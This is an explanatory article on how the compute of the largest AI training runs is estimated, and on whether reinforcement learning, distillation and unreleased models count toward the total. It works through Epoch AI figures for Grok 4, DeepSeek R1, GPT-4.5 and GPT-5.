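# What counts as the largest AI training run: reinforcement learning, distillation and unreleased models

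## How training compute is measured and how fast the largest runs have grown

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. More compute has generally produced better models, so people who follow the field use the size of the largest training run as a rough gauge of progress. The usual source for these figures is Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

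That growth rate depends on decisions about what to count as part of a training run and which runs to compare. These decisions made little difference while one stage of training used nearly all the compute, but they have mattered a good deal since late 2024.

### The stages of training

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The model processes text in tokens, units of about a word or less. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model trains on text and other data, often trillions of tokens, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions.

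Post-training is all training after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most language models once used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, new techniques made it worthwhile to use a lot of compute in post-training. They arrived with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

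Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Synthetic data is the wider term for any training data a model wrote. Either way, another model with its own training run contributed to the result.

Many recent models also have far more parameters than they use for each token. In a mixture-of-experts design, the network contains many parallel blocks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. Training compute depends on the parameters a token passes through, which are called active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active, so using the total would overstate its training compute almost elevenfold.

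The usual figure for training compute covers only the final training run, meaning the pretraining and post-training that produced one named model. It leaves out experiments, failed attempts and abandoned models, which count toward a company's development compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs.

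### Two formulas

Sometimes a developer simply publishes the number. Otherwise analysts have two main ways to work it out, both of which appear in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models. One counts the operations:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time.

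Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model with unusually good documentation, serves as the example in Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields. It has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^23 FLOP

The other formula starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. It falls well below 100% because chips wait for memory and for one another; 30 to 50% is typical of large runs. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours for Llama 2 70B, equivalent to about 1,000 chips running for 72 days. The chips were Nvidia A100s, with a peak of about 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second, and the example assumes 40% utilization:

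1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12×10^14) × 0.40 = 7.7×10^23 FLOP

The two answers differ by about 9%, and the figure in Epoch AI's table of notable models, 8.1×10^23, lies halfway between them.

When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. Epoch AI illustrates the hardware method with ImageGPT, OpenAI's 2020 image model. OpenAI disclosed that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. To reach an estimate of 8.1×10^21 FLOP, the analysts had to assume a utilization of 30% and a number format, which determines the chip's peak speed. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35×10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision, so a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one, even though chips perform low-precision operations faster.

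### When the developer discloses nothing

Outsiders know neither the token count nor the chip-hours for many of the largest models, so they sometimes estimate compute from training cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a ninefold range of 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch divided a known training cost by a cloud provider's rental prices. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, but this can't be converted into an exact FLOP count because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute GPT-4 used.

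When even that isn't possible, analysts infer compute from test scores. They collect models whose compute is known and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They use each curve to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed, then take the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI checked the method by leaving out one known model at a time and estimating its compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6×10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

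Estimating training compute from benchmark scores is the most general fallback, but it has two weaknesses. Training methods improve, so a newer model needs less compute to reach the same score, and curves fitted to older models overestimate its compute. The method also fails for reasoning models, because their scores depend on how long they work on an answer as well as on their training. Epoch AI therefore declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. RL is likely to account for a large share of the compute used to train such models.

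Each database entry carries a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The label often depends on the quality of the source. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, an estimate based on a detailed leak or an engineer's remarks on a podcast would be "likely", while one based on other models of similar ability would be "speculative".

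GPT-4 is the usual starting point for recent trends, but Epoch AI uses its training compute as an example of a "speculative" estimate. The figure, 2.1×10^25 FLOP, is based on secondhand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware. Taken literally, the "speculative" label means the true value could be anywhere from about 7×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 FLOP. The real uncertainty is probably narrower, but Epoch AI has made large revisions to its estimates for other models. Between an earlier list and a later table, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 more than tripled, from 6.4×10^25 to 2.1×10^26 FLOP, and its estimate for xAI's Grok 3 fell by about a quarter, from 4.6×10^26 to 3.5×10^26 FLOP.

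### The trend of four to five times a year

The phrase "four to five times a year" comes from a 2024 Epoch AI analysis of data up to May of that year. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date for several groups of models. A constant slope on this scale means that compute grows by the same multiple each year.

| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | Uncertainty range |
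|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at publication | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest at publication | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The analysts then tested the rate on models they already had estimates for. They started from GPT-3, which used about 3×10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth would put the largest model at 1×10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth would put it at 3×10^25. GPT-4, at about 2×10^25, falls between the two. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5×10^25 that December, also falls between the predictions of 4×10^25 and 8×10^25.

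The estimated growth rate depended little on how many of the largest models were included in the fit. For every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, growth since 2010 was between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. Including two RL systems, DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, made more difference. These Go programs had used most of their compute to simulate games as training data. Growth after the 2018 slowdown was 3.3 times a year with both in the sample and 4.2 times without them. Epoch AI excluded them as untypical of modern machine learning.

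Epoch AI's later table has different figures for those two programs. It lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a Google translation system from the year before. A program that small could not have changed the trend. The new figure probably omits the simulated games, though the table doesn't include a reason for the change.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5, 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen roughly 10,000-fold in all. A separate Epoch AI summary page gives a 90% interval of four to six times for the annual growth.

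### A fitted line and a line of records

The dashboard's line runs through models that were among the five largest by compute on the day they were published.

A different line joins only the record runs, each the largest up to its date. Poleg, in *Frontier training compute*, draws this kind of line from the same database. It stays flat until a bigger model appears and then jumps. These are the main steps since 2020 in the table from Epoch AI, leaving out rises of less than a fifth:

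| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 |
| FLAN 137B | Google | September 2021 | 2.0×10^24 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10^24 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0×10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5×10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 |

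The record for training compute stood for fourteen months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then rose sevenfold in a day. Growth measured by the record alone would have looked stalled in January 2025 and very fast in March. The fitted line smooths this out because no single model determines it.

This smoothing can hide a period in which the record doesn't grow. After Grok 4 appeared, the fifth-largest model in the table was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with a tenth of Grok 4's compute. A new model could therefore join the top five at 6×10^25 FLOP and help sustain the fitted growth trend without approaching the record. Frontier compute can be growing fivefold a year by this measure even if no model has beaten the record for a year.

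The model trained with the most compute is not necessarily the best. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

### The database's own counting rules

A model must have a learning component, reliable documentation and an actual training run to enter the database. The trend for notable models uses a narrower set. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* defines a model as notable if it meets any one of these tests: more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can also add models at their discretion. When a family has several versions, they prefer the one that used the most compute.

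Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning, so post-training counts in principle. For a model built on an existing base model, the total includes the base model's compute. For example, Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at 3.4×10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with further training, much of it RL, at 4.0×10^24. However, only 260 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's field guide have a figure for fine-tuning compute. A copy of the database that DataHub last updated in March 2026 also has columns for post-training compute and for the compute used to generate distillation or synthetic data.

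Counting a base model's compute toward every model built on it can lead to double counting. If five products share one pretraining run, each product's total includes that run, and a tally of "models above 10^25 FLOP" would show five large runs instead of one. Epoch AI therefore does not count later releases on the same base separately in its list of models above that size, and its projections of model numbers include only models that involved a new training run. This rule does not apply to its database, where DeepSeek-R1 has its own row.

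### The current record holder

The latest explicit ranking is on Epoch AI's summary page, which in September 2026 listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. The ranking may be out of date, because the same page lists the largest AI data center as equivalent to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI's November dashboard includes one equivalent to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's detailed table also puts Grok 4 first, but its newest entry dates from September 2025.

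A model can top the ranking only if someone has estimated its compute, and Epoch AI has a figure for just 38% of its entries. Large reasoning models from secretive developers are the hardest to estimate, for the reasons above. Grok 4 is therefore best described as the largest run with a published Epoch AI estimate as of September 2026, since a company may have trained a larger model that has no published estimate.

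### The choices in dispute

The definition seems to include RL, since it covers all post-training. But RL compute is harder to estimate than pretraining compute because the model must also generate its attempts, and developers seldom disclose how much compute they use for RL. Omitting it barely changed the total when post-training was 1% of training compute, but may now make the total far too low.

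It is less settled whether a smaller model's total should include the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model that generated its training data. Epoch AI raised the question in 2025 without answering it. The database's distillation column covers only the compute used to generate the data, not to train the teacher.

The database can also include models that a company trained but did not release. "Unreleased" is one of its access categories, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has an entry although Meta had only previewed it. The database cannot include a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

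All of these also require choosing a date for each run. Epoch AI dates a model by its publication, announcement or release, which works well enough for GPT-3 or PaLM. But a teacher model that never goes on sale has no release date, a company may use a model internally for months before announcing it, and a developer can keep adding compute through RL long after pretraining ends. If training compute grows fivefold a year, moving a run's date by six months changes its position relative to the trend by a factor of 2.2, as much as the average error of a compute estimate based on benchmark scores.

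## Grok 4 and the counting of reinforcement learning

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, less than five months after Grok 3. The two models probably used about the same amount of compute in pretraining, and most of what xAI added for Grok 4 was RL. Grok 4 is therefore a record run only if RL counts. Under a rule that counts pretraining alone, it roughly ties with Grok 3.

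### What xAI disclosed

xAI said in its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips. It had also gathered many more problems whose answers a program can check, which had previously come mostly from mathematics and coding. It reported a sixfold gain in training efficiency and the use of "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously".

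xAI didn't spell out what had grown tenfold, and people understood the phrase in different ways. The journalist Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. A news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, applied the factor to the whole of training. So did Musk. At the launch, according to R&D World, he said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and by another to Grok 4, for "100 times more training than Grok 2". xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model.

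Musk's figure can't be right if it refers to FLOP. Epoch AI put Grok 2 at 3.0×10^25 FLOP, so a hundredfold increase would be 3×10^27. If Colossus consisted entirely of Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 200,000 of them running at 40% utilization would need more than 14 months to do that. With 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the peak speed, the run would still take about seven months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also called it dubious that xAI had completed a run of even 10^27 FLOP.

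A tenfold increase in RL alone is much easier to believe, because Grok 3's RL stage was small. It also matches a slide from the launch video, which showed Grok 4's pretraining equal to Grok 3's, and Grok 4's RL equal to its own pretraining. It is unclear from the slide whether "equal" referred to FLOP or to time on the chips.

### How Epoch AI arrived at 5×10^26 FLOP

The estimate for Grok 4 builds on the one for Grok 3. Musk said that Grok 3's pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2's, which would be 3.0×10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* linked the run to a cluster of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running for three months at 40% utilization would perform about 3.1×10^26 FLOP, which is nearly the same. Both results are closer to Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 3, 3.5×10^26, than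 to its earlier one of 4.6×10^26.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, assuming a scale-up from what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3. At rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour, that comes to $490 million. A second method, which added the cost of electricity to a share of the chips' purchase price, gave the same total. Epoch AI cautioned that xAI's public statements were often vague and that both the FLOP and chip-hour estimates were quite uncertain.

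The FLOP and chip-hour figures are hard to reconcile. If 246 million H100-hours produced 5×10^26 FLOP, the chips averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak. That is above the usual 30 to 50%, and RL should have pulled the average down. If xAI did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, the average would be a more ordinary 29% of their 8-bit peak. Otherwise, either the FLOP figure is too high or the chip-hour figure is too low.

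Subtracting Grok 3's compute from Grok 4's gives a first estimate of the compute used for RL, assuming the two had equal pretraining. The earlier Grok 3 estimate leaves 0.4×10^26 FLOP for RL, or 8% of Grok 4's total, and the later one leaves 1.5×10^26, or 30%. Both are well below the half that "pretraining scale" suggests. But the difference between two rough estimates is very rough, and "pretraining scale" may refer to something other than FLOP.

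### Where RL compute goes

RL uses the same operations as pretraining but in different proportions, because the model has to write its own training material.

1. **Writing.** The model writes attempts at a problem, usually several for each one. Every token it writes takes one prediction, or about 2 FLOP per active parameter.
2. **Scoring.** A program can check a mathematical answer or run tests on a piece of code for almost no FLOP. If a second model judges the attempts instead, it uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter of its own for each token it reads.
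3. **Learning.** The training algorithm processes the scored attempts and adjusts the model, at about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, as in pretraining.

Developers also throw some attempts away. If a model solves a problem every time, or never, its attempts all receive the same score and don't show which approach works better. Discarded attempts add to the cost of writing but not to the cost of learning. Altogether:

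RL compute ≈ active parameters × (2 × tokens written + 6 × tokens learned from) + scoring

DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company's first widely used reasoning model, serves as an example. It has 37 billion active parameters. In an estimate that Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites, the analyst Ege Erdil supposed that the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens during RL:

Writing: 2 × (3.7×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 1.5×10^23 FLOP

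Learning: 6 × (3.7×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 4.4×10^23 FLOP

The sum is 5.9×10^23 FLOP, which agrees with Erdil's figure of about 6×10^23. It assumes that DeepSeek used every attempt and that scoring took no compute. If DeepSeek had discarded half the tokens, the total would fall to 3.7×10^23. If a judge of the same size had read every attempt, the total would rise to 7.4×10^23. An outsider who knew exactly how many tokens the model wrote could therefore still be wrong about the total by a factor of two.

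Analysts don't always apply the same formula. For Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, Epoch AI used 6 × parameters × tokens, which counts the compute for training on the tokens but not for generating them. The omission hardly matters for a model whose RL took less than 10^20 FLOP, but for a large run it would leave out a quarter of the total.

### FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

Generating text accounts for a minority of the FLOP in RL but can take up most of the time. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once, but a model generating text must produce its tokens in order because each depends on the ones before. For every new token, the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Developers reduce this delay by generating many attempts at the same time, but long attempts fill up the memory,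 and chips can sit idle while the last few finish.

Suppose learning runs at 40% utilization and writing at 5%. If DeepSeek-R1's RL had worked this way, writing would have taken a quarter of the FLOP but nearly three quarters of the chip time, and average utilization would have been about 15%. xAI charged five times as much for tokens that Grok 4 wrote ($15 per million) as for tokens it read ($3 per million), according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Prices don't track costs exactly, but one would expect such a difference if writing used the chips much less efficiently.

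This is why "RL equal to pretraining" is ambiguous. Imagine a developer that uses 100,000 H100s for 30 days of pretraining at 40% utilization and then for 30 days of RL at 10%:

| Unit | Pretraining | RL | RL's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 72 million | 72 million | 50% |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $144 million | $144 million | 50% |
| FLOP | 1.0×10^26 | 2.6×10^25 | 20% |

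The developer could truthfully say that it had spent as much on RL as on pretraining, although RL used only a quarter as many operations.

The size of the gap in practice is uncertain. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the Epoch AI analysts Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining. For RL, the body of their article gives 5 to 20%, but the appendix, which describes the actual simulation, gives 1 to 10%. They don't explain the difference. At the geometric mean of each range, an hour of RL yields 44% as many FLOP as an hour of pretraining under the assumptions in the body, and 14% under those in the appendix. One quarter lies between the two. They chose these ranges for Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower memory and slower links between chips, so the utilization levels may be too low for xAI's cluster.

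The different readings give quite different totals for Grok 4. The last two rows of the table below use Epoch AI's later Grok 3 estimate as the pretraining figure. All amounts are in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Reading | Pretraining | RL | Total | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's total minus its earlier Grok 3 estimate | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 8% |
| Epoch AI's total minus its later Grok 3 estimate | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 30% |
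| Equal chip-hours, RL at a quarter of the utilization | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 20% |
| Equal FLOP | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 50% |

"Pretraining scale" most naturally means equal chip-hours, since a company plans and pays for its cluster by the hour. This reading also fits more easily into the time available. At 10% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, all 200,000 chips would have needed about 200 days to match pretraining's 3.5×10^26 FLOP in RL, but only about 50 days to perform the 0.9×10^26 FLOP implied by equal chip-hours. Equal chip-hours would put Grok 4's total slightly below Epoch AI's figure and about a quarter above Grok 3's pretraining. RL's share of the FLOP is probably between a tenth and a third.

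xAI's sixfold efficiency gain adds another uncertainty. It could mean that each chip performed more operations per hour, which would raise the FLOP count for a given amount of chip time. It could also mean that the model improved more for each operation, which would leave the count unchanged.

### DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours

DeepSeek has published how long its chips spent on each stage of training, so its models can be used to check these methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 took 2.664 million H800-hours of pretraining, 119,000 hours of training on longer texts and 5,000 hours of post-training. Post-training was less than 0.2% of the total of 2.788 million hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

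The pretraining figures match the formula for counting operations. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their peak 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* called this utilization unspectacular and attributed it to V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek had spread the experts over many chips, which had to exchange data for almost every token.

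DeepSeek kept the cost of R1 to itself until a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported a cost of $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. An online summary of the paper, *DeepSeek R1*, breaks the figure down:

| Phase | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
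|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier model trained with RL alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

News reports blurred the distinction between these phases. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* said that DeepSeek had trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 chips. That comes to 41,000 chip-hours, or $82,000, so it covers only R1 itself. Most of the $294,000 went into R1-Zero. The work on R1 took 5.3% as many chip-hours as V3 if R1-Zero is included and 1.6% if it is not.

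The disclosure shows that Erdil's earlier compute estimate was far too high. Even at 100% utilization, 147,000 H800-hours yield 5.2×10^23 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, less than the 6×10^23 he had estimated. At a more realistic 10%, they yield about 5×10^22, or 1.5% of V3's pretraining compute rather than nearly 20%. The formula above then implies that the model generated and trained on about 180 billion tokens, not 2 trillion. Erdil's cost estimate of about $1 million was much closer, at 3.4 times the disclosed amount.

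Epoch AI's table of models still seems to contain the old estimate, since its totals for V3 and R1 differ by exactly 6×10^23 FLOP. Correcting this would lower R1's total by only about 14%, but would shrink the RL part roughly tenfold. A tenfold error in RL compute mattered little while RL was a small fraction of training, but in a model like Grok 4 it could change which training run counts as the largest.

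DeepSeek has since put much more into post-training. In its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining, over 50 times the share it had reported for V3 a year earlier and about twice the share for R1. DeepSeek gave the budget as a share of cost, so the share of FLOP may well have been lower.

### How fast RL has grown

When OpenAI presented o3, four months after o1, it showed a chart plotting both models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI's presenters didn't say which compute they meant, but Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved around 25% of the problems, which a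 model could hardly have done if that figure included its pretraining.

The chart doesn't show how much compute either model used in absolute terms. For its estimate of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the RL for each o-series model used 1% to 30% as much compute as its base model, presumably GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. He said that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to increase it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

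A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase per year, and no developer could sustain that for long. Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that RL compute would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year if the pace held, and would then grow only as fast as training compute overall. The projection started from DeepSeek-R1's supposed 6×10^23 FLOP. A starting point of 5×10^22 FLOP would make the predicted date about four months later.

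Grok 4 fits the same pattern, with ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, which was released five months earlier. If Grok 4's RL took 0.9×10^26 FLOP, Grok 3's took about 0.09×10^26, less than 3% of Grok 3's pretraining. xAI could not easily have repeated this increase, because another tenfold increase would have required more than twice as many chip-hours as it had used on Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, even with no new pretraining. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, used about ten times as much RL as o3, but he inferred this from test scores.

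By late 2025, according to Transformer, effective post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining. Evidence from 2026 is less direct. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public that January and disclosed their spending on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars, so their estimate of RL's cost depends on the utilization they assumed. A given amount of RL costs about three times as much under the ranges in their appendix as under those in the body. RL's share of the budget could therefore be large even when its share of the FLOP is modest.

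### Whether to count it

The basic reason to count RL is that it changes the model's parameters, as pretraining does. Grok 4 is the product of both stages, so there's no obvious reason to count the operations used in pretraining and leave out those used in RL.

RL has also produced some of the largest recent gains in ability. OpenAI's o1 did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to a new kind of training rather than to much more compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind.

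That example supports counting RL, but it also shows that the count may reveal little about a model's ability. Leaving out post-training would lower the cheaper model's cost from $22 million to $20 million, and neither figure would show that it performs as well as a model costing $202 million. Larger amounts of RL seem to have the opposite problem, adding a lot of compute for relatively little gain in ability. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare training a reasoning model more with RL to letting it use more compute on each answer. A gain that takes 100 times more compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times more RL. In his view, RL improved models so quickly because it started from a very low base. The total of pretraining and RL is therefore a much better measure of the resources that went into a model than of its ability.

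A practical objection to counting RL is that developers disclose too little about it. To count the operations, analysts need to know how many attempts the model wrote, how many the developer kept and how the scoring worked. Chip-hours help less than they do for pretraining, because RL utilization could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, according to the ranges Denain and Wu give. Epoch AI has pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures the training compute of its reasoning models. This uncertainty justifies wide error bars on an RL estimate rather than an estimate of zero. Zero was nearly right for DeepSeek-V3, but for Grok 4 it would probably omit at least tens of millions of dollars of RL compute.

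Another objection to counting RL is that much of it looks like ordinary use of a model. A chip generating attempts at a mathematics problem does the same work as one answering a customer. But the developer feeds the attempts back into training, and the model could not learn without them. This reply also applies to synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100-hours, about 10^23 FLOP and less than 1% of the compute used to train its base model. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and o1, but Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on reasoning generated by R1. Microsoft did the same for Phi-4-reasoning with text from o3-mini. Epoch AI concluded that it was ambiguous what should count as reasoning training.

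Current practice isn't consistent either. Erdil's figure for R1 includes the compute used to generate attempts, but Epoch AI's later figure for AlphaGo Zero seems to leave out the simulated games, which are the same kind of work. A consistent rule could count the compute for everything a model writes for its own training and list the compute for text from other models separately. Failed RL runs and trials of different problem sets would remain part of development compute, like failed pretraining runs.

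The hardest objection to answer is that an RL run has no clear end. Pretraining stops after a planned number of tokens, but a developer can pause RL, release the model, and resume the next day. Suppose a company adds 10^25 FLOP of RL each month to a model with 3.5×10^26 FLOP of pretraining and releases every update. The total rises slightly with each release and reaches 4.7×10^26 FLOP after a year. If the model was the largest in the world at the start, each of the twelve updates sets a new record, even though none involved a large new run.

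Counting compute up to each named release gives a well-defined total, but it doesn't settle whether the release is a new run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 involved no new pretraining. xAI hasn't said whether Grok 4 began from a new pretraining run or from Grok 3's. If Grok 4 began from Grok 3's, the same rule would make the two a single model, even though Epoch AI's list of the largest runs treats Grok 4 as a new record.

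## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5: a successor trained with less compute

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, a month after Grok 4. It probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. Before GPT-5, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered GPT than for the previous one. Another hundredfold increase from GPT-4 would have taken about 2×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is 5×10^25 FLOP, 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4 and about a quarter of its figure for GPT-4.5.

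The comparison covers only final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose over the same period, and GPT-5 may not have involved a new full-scale pretraining run.

### Estimating two undisclosed models

OpenAI published very little about how it built either model. For GPT-4.5, it withheld the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods, as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* noted at the time.

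For GPT-5, Epoch AI counted operations. It assumed about 100 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion tokens of training data, neither of which OpenAI has confirmed:

6 × (1×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that pretraining used about 3×10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 50 trillion tokens. It allowed for RL compute of 10% to 200% of the pretraining compute, so the total could be between 3.3×10^25 and 9×10^25 FLOP. Its median estimate for the total, 5×10^25 FLOP, implies about 2×10^25 FLOP of RL, two thirds as much as pretraining.

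The token count may be too low. Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a small open model with 5.1 billion active parameters. Its training took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 3×10^24 FLOP, enough to pretrain the model on nearly 100 trillion tokens. If GPT-5 was also pretrained on 100 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 6×10^25 FLOP, and the same allowance for RL gives a total of up to 1.8×10^26 FLOP.

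More evidence is available about GPT-4.5's hardware. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and thought the run had probably lasted from May to September 2024. Epoch's low and high values for each input are the 10th and 90th percentiles. The table below shows what these values imply, using geometric means for the middle column and 40% utilization for the FLOP.

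| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.2×10^26 | 2.6×10^26 | 5.6×10^26 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

Epoch AI's later table of models lists 2.1×10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5. That total would require 32% utilization over the middle number of chip-hours, which is ordinary for a large run. It is also exactly ten times the figure for GPT-4. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* had also suggested a tenfold increase, based on a remark by OpenAI about what each new order of magnitude of compute brings.

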